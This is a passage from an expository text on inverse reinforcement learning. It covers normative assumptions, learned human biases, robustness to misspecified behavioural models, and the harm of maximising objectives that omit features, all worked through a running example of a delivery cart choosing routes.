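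If a planner and reward fit the person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only one short extra instruction to output the policy, and another to turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "take B whatever the reward is" with a reward of zero. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The anti-rational pair is about as complex as the true one, since it only adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward.

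The true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, though Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture this. A correct description of human planning would have to include details such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions.

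The words "slightly" and "about" in this argument matter because small differences in program length can greatly change an explanation's probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves that probability, so a minus sign that takes ten bits would make one of the two opposite rewards about a thousand times less likely than the other. Which reward is favoured depends on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is shorter to write in the chosen programming language, which has nothing to do with what people want.

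### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be deduced from behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. One example would be that people usually do fairly well at getting what they want.

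The obvious reply to the impossibility result is to consider only a few plausible planners. Evans and colleagues built a learner that does this, and it reaches sensible conclusions about cafés and doughnuts. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it considers only six planners, none of them anti-rational, so its success depends on a normative assumption that the researchers built in. That is fair, but almost everyone would accept the assumption that people are not anti-rational, which is a reason for optimism.

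Such mild assumptions can still be too weak to determine the best action. The hurried courier's record shows only that w is half the factor by which the courier overcounts minutes. If we assume this factor is between 1 and 2, w can be between 0.5 and 1. Route D is best at the bottom of this range, and route B is best above 0.6.

Kim and colleagues propose setting a limit on the expert's regret instead of choosing a planner. The limit is itself a normative assumption. The hurried courier's average regret on the old routes is just under 1.5 minutes. If someone correctly declares a limit of 1.5 minutes, the feasible values of w run from about 0.01 to 1. This range includes the true value, but also many values that favour D.

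### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to infer how people plan instead of guessing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the true reward for some tasks, learns the planner from these and then infers the rewards of the others. In the other, the learner knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

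They tested these methods on grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares and twelve simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random noise. The table gives the true reward earned by acting optimally on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
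| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Planner learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Planner learned with no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But for an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score by about ten points, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation did better for all the demonstrators without random noise, but it scored below 10 per cent for two of the noisy ones and did worse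 on average than both successful learning methods.

The method with no starting point shows that the impossibility result is a practical problem. It earned almost no reward, yet it best predicted what the optimal demonstrator would do on grids with new walls, with 72 per cent accuracy, against 62 to 64 per cent for the two successful learning methods. Choosing a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with the useless reward.

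In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from many tasks for which both people's behaviour and the true rewards are known. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, however irrational it is. On the grids from Shah and colleagues' study, the method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator.

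A robot can also learn a reward from demonstrations that aren't attempts at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed only a reach towards the goal, as a person might point. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal exactly. One trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

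The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. On a version of the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes inferred a reward the robot could exploit.

The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way during training and use. Suppose a network learns from hurried couriers to double the apparent value of the lawn. If it then watches a courier who isn't in a hurry, it infers w = 2 instead of 1 and sends the cart along A, at a cost of 10 instead of 9.

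Schwarzer and colleagues experimented with simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards they knew. *Human irrationality*, which also relies on simulation, explains why real people are harder to use. Researchers could ask people to report their rewards, but those reports may also be biased. If the researchers are wrong about these biases, the test data will contain the same errors as the training data.

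### When a known bias helps

If a learner correctly models someone's bias, that person's behaviour can reveal more than a rational person's would. Suppose couriers always take the route that seems best to them. An unbiased courier takes B whether w is 0.7 or 1.3, but a courier who counts minutes double takes C if w is 0.7 and B if it is 1.3. A learner that accounts for the double counting can therefore tell these values apart.

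*Human irrationality* reports the same effect in simulations. The researchers created biased planners by changing the equation that defines optimal behaviour one part at a time, such as the probabilities to model optimism or the discounting to model short-sightedness. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested, including random noise, were at some strength more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

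They found a clear example in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them gave the learner about as much information as narrowing the four rewards down to two.

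The benefit disappears if the learner wrongly assumes that a biased person makes only random mistakes. In some of these tests, the learner would have done better to ignore the person and rely on its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes random mistakes then infers that the two rewards are almost equally good.

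The learner doesn't always need to know the exact strength of the bias. In many of the simulations, knowing the right kind of bias was enough to do much better than assuming random mistakes. The same is true of the hurried courier, who counts each minute as two. A learner that assumes the courier counts each minute as 1.5 infers w = 0.75 and correctly chooses B over D. Assuming any factor between 1.2 and 3 leads to B, but a learner that assumes a factor of 4 infers w = 2 and sends the cart along A.

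## How accurate must the model of the expert be?

A learner doesn't need to know exactly how much the hurried courier overcounts minutes, because any guess between 1.2 and 3 leads it to the right route. This tolerance is useful because every behavioural model is somewhat wrong. Nobody chooses routes by the Boltzmann formula, and a more realistic formula would still omit some influences on people's choices. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the reward, learned rewards would become safer as psychology improved. Otherwise, even an excellent model would give no assurance that the learned reward was safe.

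Researchers who have studied this question mathematically reach opposite conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are optimistic that better models of people will give better rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Measuring the error in a model

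Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and fixes the cost of a minute at 1, so that only w is unknown. The true w is 1, but the courier takes C more often than the model predicts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction for w = 1 | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| Courier's actual choices | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The best-fitting value is w = 0.83, because a courier who crosses the lawn this often seems to mind it less.

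Hong and colleagues measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = sum of P(a) × log(P(a) ÷ Q(a)) over all actions a

where P(a) is the probability that the expert takes action a and Q(a) is the model's prediction. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as they move apart. For this courier it is 0.047. In a task with many states, we average it over the states the expert visits. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, which here is (1 − 0.83)² = 0.03.

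### A tiny quirk that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however strict, there is an expert who stays within the limit in every state and under every possible reward, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. They say the squared error is more than half of the largest possible value. Their proof supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of the range can't be further than half the range from the truth, but that is still a very large error.

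In one example, an expert picks a number a between 0 and 1. The reward for a is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), so an expert with θ near 0 prefers low numbers and one with θ near 1 prefers high numbers. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees a single choice of a = 1, and infers that θ is close to 1.

The real expert is Boltzmann-rational with one quirk. If θ is below 0.001, the expert picks numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more often than the model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the quirk affects fewer than one choice in a million, so the model is almost perfect. But a learner that knew about the quirk would infer from a = 1 that θ is close to 0, the opposite end of the range.

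Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice. The expert's quirk has to occur at exactly the actions in the data, as if someone had designed the expert after seeing the demonstrations. The observed action is also unrepresentative. It is the single most likely number for this expert, but the expert would almost never choose it or a number very close to it.

### When a small error stays small

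Their second theorem gives conditions that exclude such cases. Under them, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) × divergence

where the expectation is over the demonstrations the expert might produce. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound.

The proof is short if the learner has unlimited data. The learner chooses the w that makes the courier's trips most probable. At the true w, the average log-probability of a trip is exactly the divergence below that of a perfect fit, so no other w can raise it by more than the divergence. Suppose that the average log-probability, as a function of w, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then moving a distance x from the maximum lowers it by at least (c/2)x². The learner's w is at the maximum, and the true w gives a value at most the divergence lower, so the squared distance between them is at most (2/c)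 × divergence.

The curvature requirement is called strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues impose it on both the assumed model and the expert's real behaviour. Once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Strong log-concavity also requires that the curve never becomes flat, so one reward always fits the data better than its neighbours.

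For the cart's three routes, c is the smallest variance in metres of lawn over the values of w that the learner considers. If w can be anywhere from 0 to 2, c is 0.79 and 2/c is 2.5. The squared error is then at most 2.5 × 0.047 = 0.12, so the learner's w lies between 0.65 and 1.35. Route B is best for all of these values, so the learner is sure to choose correctly.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the range of w grows. A courier with a high w almost always takes A, whatever the exact value of w, so the curve is nearly flat at high values. 2/c rises to 11 if w can go up to 3, and to about 550 if w can go up to 5. A large divergence also makes the bound useless. For the courier who counts minutes double, the divergence from the β = 1 model is 1.1, and the bound allows an error of 1.7 even with w between 0 and 2.

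Hong and colleagues show that ordinary tasks can violate the condition. In a 3 by 3 grid, a person starts in the centre, and going up leads to the better of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, the person becomes less likely to go up, and then more likely. A person who goes up could equally well have θ = 2 or θ = 8, so a slight error in the model can move the estimate from one to the other.

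They also bound the divergence itself for two biases. If the expert discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| ÷ ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

A similar bound applies to experts with false beliefs about the dynamics. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and an expert whose discount factor is 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500.

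### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small divergences go with small reward errors when the biases are natural ones.

| Task | What the learner had to infer | How the expert differed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8 by 4 grids | Value of the goal, between 1 and 4 | Underestimated the risk of slipping, or was short-sighted |
| Lunar Lander with continuous controls | Position of the landing pad, from 0 to 1 | Misjudged the engines' power, or was still learning |
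| Lunar Lander with simple controls | Position of the landing pad, from 0 to 1 | Behaved like a policy cloned from 10 people |

On the grids, the goal was worth 3, a closer waypoint was worth 1, and lava traps were worth nothing. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. An expert who underestimated this risk headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice, while a short-sighted expert stopped at the waypoint too readily. As either bias grew, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence. On one grid, the reward error was more sensitive to false beliefs about slipping than on the others, but the divergence also rose faster there, so the divergence was a better warning sign than the size of the bias.

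Hong and colleagues also ran tests in Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. They varied how well the expert understood the engines and, in a separate test, how much of its training a simulated expert had completed. They repeated each test with 10 separate samples, each giving the learner 10,000 observations. Both tests showed the same pattern as the grids.

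For the third task, the researchers pooled recordings from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before the lander had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal player as the learner's model, then made the model more accurate in steps by mixing in a larger share of the cloned human policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model produced a terrible reward.

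These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in that the learner had to infer only one number each time, and every other part of the reward was already correct. In the human test, the model of the expert also improved unusually evenly, moving straight towards the right answer. Progress in psychology is more likely to correct some errors and leave others untouched.

### Robustness to misspecification

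Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward the expert might have. Let f be the learner's model, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the rule the expert really follows. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε

Here R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is any reward that explains the expert's behaviour under the learner's model. The distance between them is measured with STARC, which is small only when a reward is safe to optimise in place of the true one. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the learner would infer a reward within ε of the true one if its model were right, and that the expert never behaves in a way the model rules out.

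The model of an always-optimal expert fails this test for any small ε, because the ranking of policies is ambiguous even when the model is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy each pass the test for a given expert if and only if, for every true reward, the expert acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. For example, if the true w is 1, a courier who counts each minute as 1.1 acts like an unhurried courier with w = 0.91, which is a STARC distance of 0.08 from the true reward. A courier who counts each minute as 2 acts like one with w = 0.5, at a distance of 0.77.

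This condition is hard to check for a real person, so they also consider any expert whose policy is always close to the model's prediction. They prove that a model is robust to all such experts only if it always predicts very different policies for very different rewards. Otherwise, the model predicts nearly the same policy for two very different rewards. An expert could then behave under each reward as the model predicts for the other, and the learner would confuse the two rewards.

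No continuous model meets this requirement. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as in Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Consider a courier who barely cares about the route, with a cost of 0.001 for each minute and each metre, and an opposite courier who enjoys both to the same slight degree:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely dislikes minutes and lawn | 33.34% | 33.38% | 33.28% |
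| Barely likes minutes and lawn | 33.32% | 33.29% | 33.39% |

The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. Yet an error of 0.1 percentage points in the model is enough to make the learner mistake one courier for the other.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero, which seem unlikely. An expert with such a reward acts almost at random, so the learner would have some warning. Requiring rewards to have a minimum overall size doesn't solve the problem, because adding potential shaping can make both tiny rewards large enough without changing either policy. The requirement would have to apply to the part of the reward that affects how policies compare.

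Rewards are also hard to infer from very consistent experts. With β = 10, couriers with w = 0.7 and w = 1.2 both take B on more than 99.7 per cent of trips, although the STARC distance between their rewards is 0.55.

### A small error in the discount factor

The result about discounting is harder to dismiss because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they proved that any error in the discount factor can prevent a learner from recovering the exact ranking of policies. They expected a small error to leave the ranking nearly right and called for further work, but their later analysis showed that this isn't guaranteed.

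The reason, as in the earlier example of the cart at the fountain, is that potential shaping cancels at only one discount factor. Suppose we shape a reward using γ₁, which adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, and an agent then discounts at γ₂. When the agent enters a state with potential Φ, it gains γ₁Φ. When it leaves on the next step, it loses Φ, which counts as γ₂Φ because it comes one step later. The difference is

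γ₁Φ − γ₂Φ = (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ

Over a whole journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping therefore adds

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every policy. The rest is zero if γ₁ = γ₂. Otherwise it depends on the route, and it can be arbitrarily large however close the two discount factors are, because the potentials can be any numbers.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, which for the cart could be the gate, the fountain and the door. Suppose going straight from the gate to the door earns −3, while going past the fountain earns −1 on each of two steps. Shaping the reward with γ₁ = 0.9 and a potential of −200 at the fountain changes the reward to −181 for the step to the fountain and 199 for the step from the fountain to the door.

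| Reward | Past the fountain, γ = 0.9 | Past the fountain, γ = 0.89 | Straight to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.90 | −1.89 | −3 |
| Shaped | −1.90 | −3.89 | −3 |

The two rewards are equivalent at a discount factor of 0.9 but favour different routes at 0.89. If the discount factors differed by only 0.001, a potential of −2,000 would have the same effect.

Suppose the courier discounts at 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. If a reward fits the courier's behaviour under the learner's assumption, so does every shaped version of it, including versions that are badly wrong at 0.89. Planning at 0.9 instead doesn't help, because many true rewards would produce the same behaviour at 0.89, and the best behaviour at 0.9 can differ between them.

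Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, no guarantee below a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible, provided that actions affect what happens next. A reward that scores every policy the same is exactly 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't, so the best possible guarantee is no better than that of a learner that has learned nothing. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60° angle between rewards and a right angle gives 0.71, although they describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly perpendicular.

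Errors in the dynamics, even for a single action in a single state, have the same effect through redistribution, as with the penalties for wet grass.

These results hold for any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under shaping or redistribution, not only for Boltzmann-rational experts. Redistribution shouldn't change a sensible model's predictions, so a more psychologically realistic model won't automatically avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better.

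### Why the two analyses disagree

The courier who barely cares about the route shows one reason. If the learner mistakes this courier for one with the opposite preferences, it gets each weight wrong by only 0.002. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error is 0.000008, so a small error in the model has led to a small error in the reward. By the STARC measure, the error in the reward is as large as it can be. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance to avoid assumptions about where a machine would use the reward, and they recognise that better measures exist.

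Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. The two objections are connected. If the learner's parameters include shaping potentials, changing those potentials does not affect the predicted behaviour. The log-probability is then flat in those directions, so c is zero and 2/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the cases that Skalse and Abate use to prove their own theorem.

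The analyses also differ in what counts as failure. Hong and colleagues bound an average over possible sets of demonstrations and measure the model's error only at the expert's true reward. Skalse and Abate count a model as non-robust if there is even one bad pair of rewards, even if the learner would do well for almost every other reward.

The set of rewards the learner considers matters most in practice. Suppose the cart's reward still has only two features, minutes and lawn, but the penalty for the lawn arrives ten steps after the crossing, when the damage shows. The learner can then infer only the discounted penalty, w × γ¹⁰, from the courier's choices. If the courier discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91, the inferred w is (0.9 ÷ 0.91)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 times the true w. The small error in γ causes only a small error in w because a reward with just these two weights can't include shaping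 terms.

A longer delay makes the error worse. If the damage takes 100 steps to appear, the factor is 0.33. A machine that used this w on a campus where the damage appears immediately would take C, the worst route. So even with few features, a learner needs a much more accurate discount factor when the expert cares about distant consequences.

Limiting the size of the potentials also helps. If no potential can exceed 10 in absolute value, an error of 0.01 in a discount factor of 0.9 changes a journey's total by at most 1, apart from a term that is the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate's result relies on potentials of unlimited size.

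### What would settle practical cases

To apply Hong and colleagues' bound to a real system, someone would have to show that c isn't tiny for a reward with many parameters. They would also need to measure the divergence between the model and real people at the people's true rewards, which usually requires knowing those rewards, and then translate parameter error into regret. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

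Skalse and Abate's results show that a guarantee is missing, but not how often learners fail. Showing that IRL is unreliable in practice would require evidence that people have the troublesome rewards or that algorithms tend to infer them. To study this, Skalse and Abate suggest choosing a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95 per cent probability, and making sure that the learner picks from this set whenever it can. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the learned reward is within ε of the true one with at least 95 per cent probability. They list this kind of analysis as further work, along with finite data and experiments.

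An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers experts who act as the model predicts, but for a slightly wrong reward. It assumes that this reward is the same in every environment, which resembles the condition under which Skalse and Abate prove that errors are tolerable. The assumption would hold for the courier who counts each minute as 1.1 minutes, but not for one who hurries only on some campuses.

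In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), a demonstrator repeatedly chose among four options while learning how good they were, and an observer inferred the rewards from those choices. When the observer misjudged the demonstrator's initial uncertainty about one option, the errors in the inferred rewards were largest early on and then generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, because the demonstrator's growing experience outweighed its initial beliefs. Assuming the wrong rule for how the demonstrator turns estimates into choices also caused errors, even when the observer knew the exact choice probabilities.

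A better algorithm alone can't correct a wrong behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the behavioural model from statistical errors, which arise when the learner's functions are too simple to represent the right answer. If the behavioural model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the expert's. The paper's guarantees for finite data cover errors in estimating the policy and the values, assuming the behavioural model is correct.

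Schwarzer and colleagues argue for training on tasks with known rewards on the grounds that reward inference can be very brittle, citing both Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem supports that claim, but their experiments suggest otherwise. Known rewards would also let researchers measure the divergence directly, at least on the training tasks.

Without known rewards, the most practical protection is to restrict the rewards the learner may infer, for example to a few features with limited weights. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme case, in which the learner knows that only one transition carries any reward. An error in the discount factor then does no harm, because discounting no longer affects which policies are best. But as Skalse and Abate point out, a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.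 A learner whose inferred reward can depend only on minutes taken and lawn crossed is fairly safe from errors in the discount factor, but it cannot represent the reward of a courier who also avoids the flower beds.

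## What if the demonstrations leave out something that matters?

Suppose the university opens a new route, E, for the cart. It takes 5 minutes, crosses no lawn and runs through a hospital ward. Patients need quiet, so each trip through the ward lowers the true reward by 20. None of the routes the courier demonstrated went near the ward.

| Route | Minutes | Metres of lawn | Enters the ward | Cost if the ward has no weight | True cost |
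|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | No | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | No | 9 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 8 | No | 12 | 12 |
| E | 5 | 0 | Yes | 5 | 25 |

The courier's trips along A, B and C fit any penalty for the ward, since the penalty adds nothing to the cost of those routes. A learner that penalises large weights will therefore set the ward's weight to zero and send the cart along E, at a true cost of 25 instead of 9. A better estimate of w would not help, because without the ward penalty E has the lowest estimated cost for every w between 0.5 and 1.5. The learner needs only a rough estimate of the penalty, because any value above 4 would make it choose B instead.

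Matching the courier's features doesn't help either. A cart that takes A on 45 per cent of trips, C on 25 per cent and E on 30 per cent averages exactly 7 minutes and 2 metres of lawn, the same as the courier. But it also enters the ward on 30 per cent of trips, which raises its average true cost to 15. The feature-matching guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the true reward depends on a feature the learner lacks.

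### Four ways to miss the ward

The ward may be missing from the learner's features. The learner then represents E as 5 minutes and no lawn, and it can't learn a weight for the ward from any number of demonstrations because its model doesn't contain one.

If the ward is on the list, the demonstrations may never have tested it. More trips along A, B and C won't determine its weight, but one trip with E open could provide the missing evidence. If w is 1 and a courier who is always optimal still takes B on that trip, the penalty for the ward must be at least 4.

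A courier may also have had E available and paid too little attention to the patients. Suppose a new courier chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and weighs minutes and lawn correctly, but gives the ward only a tenth of its true importance. This courier takes E on 84 per cent of trips. The learner infers a penalty of 2 instead of 20 and sends the cart through the ward.

Finally, the courier may have acted on information that the records leave out. Suppose the ward is empty on three days in five. The courier takes E on those days, when it costs 5, and B on the others. If the records don't show whether the ward was occupied, a learner that is given w = 1 and assumes random mistakes with β = 1 infers a penalty of about 3.2. E then appears to cost 8.2, so the cart takes it every day, including when the ward is occupied.

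### What maximisation does to the things an objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when it is harmful to maximise an objective that covers only part of what people value. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The machine eventually brings this objective as close as possible to its maximum.

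The paper's example is a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5.

Well-being is very hard to measure, so suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the sum of these two gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started their simulation with high diversity and well-being. True utility rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level, and the same happened with every other pair of attributes.

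Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This holds for any weights on the included attributes, even exactly correct ones, but only if the machine can trade omitted attributes for included ones. The cart did no harm to patients while it had only routes A, B and C, because none of them let it save time by disturbing the ward.

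An attribute at its floor is only sometimes a disaster, and the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For any chosen level of utility, however low, the condition is that continuing to push the world in any one direction eventually becomes impossible or brings utility below that level. This is likely to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is. The theorem states that, under this condition, every incomplete objective of this kind eventually drives utility below the chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete objective that doesn't have this effect.

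### When the theorem applies

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but objects that the second depends too much on low floors. In one example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

with neither below zero. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops the machine from giving up any more beauty.

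Neth also points out that the second theorem rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although incomplete objectives can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. A proposed replacement, Actual Balance, compares the outcome with the present. It requires some omitted attribute to be above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than the present. If both conditions hold, maximising the incomplete objective to the end must leave people worse off than doing nothing.

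The ward meets this condition because the trip through it costs 25 and the courier's usual route costs 9. If the true cost of disturbing the patients were only 3, E would cost 8 and omitting the ward would do no harm. So to judge whether an omission is dangerous, a designer has to ask how bad it would be to lose the omitted thing completely. Neither version of the theorem establishes how soon the harm begins.

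One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is a cautious way to handle unknown features. Another is to keep updating the objective. At each stage, people include the attributes that would benefit most from slightly more resources, which in the recommender example are the ones that are currently lowest. Small changes that improve the objective then also improve true utility, so people can make steady progress if they update the objective often enough.

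This second remedy assumes that the machine never wastes resources. Without that assumption, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and the safest choice is to switch the machine off at once. Neth adds that people would have to know how much every attribute matters at every stage, including the ones they left out because they couldn't measure them.

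Even a complete list of what people care about isn't enough if the weights are badly wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that increase with every attribute people care about but may weigh them differently than people do. If the attributes are bounded, then for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful machine to that state, however little people value it.

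For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A learner that has the ward on its list but infers a penalty of 3 instead of 20 makes a similar error and still chooses E. The theorem shows only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

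### When no reward explains the expert

A missing feature can make an expert's choices impossible to explain. Suppose the courier had known about E all along and still took B every day. If the learner's only features are minutes and lawn, no weights make B strictly the best route. The mixture of A, C and E described above has the same average features as B, so under any weights its average cost equals B's, and at least one of the three routes costs no more than B. Even the best-fitting weights give B a probability of only 26 per cent under the Boltzmann formula, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four routes.

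*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of poor fit as a warning. The robot infers β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. It considers only weight vectors of length 1, since it couldn't otherwise separate their size from β. If the features are adequate, some set of weights explains the demonstration with a high β, but if an important feature is missing, β tends to be low whatever the weights are. When β is low, the robot can ask for help or largely ignore the demonstration.

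In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance that wasn't one of the features, β was low for all weights.

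The method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. When people were in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the people cared about the laptop. The cart could make the same mistake if the route through the ward took 5 minutes but also crossed 4 metres of lawn. The courier's preference for B would then fit any w between 1 and 1.5, with no sign that anything was missing.

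A low β can also be a false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's measure was to lower the cup immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt even though the robot had the right feature. The robot identified the goal only after combining all 12 demonstrations. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the robot measures the feature differently from how people think about it.

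Bobu and colleagues ran a second study in which 12 people physically corrected the arm as it moved. In some tasks, people tried to turn the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was the distance to the table. A robot with a fixed β treated these pushes as evidence about the table and learned a preference that nobody had. The robot that estimated β learned less from corrections that its feature couldn't explain. It had significantly lower regret in tasks with a missing feature, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright. When the right feature was included, regret didn't differ significantly between the two robots.

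The warning also doesn't show what is missing, and Bobu and colleagues expect it to become less reliable as robots consider more possible rewards, because one of them will usually explain any single demonstration. Most importantly, the warning can appear only if the expert faced a choice in which the missing feature mattered. Minutes and lawn explain the courier's choices among A, B and C perfectly, so the learner gets no warning before E opens.

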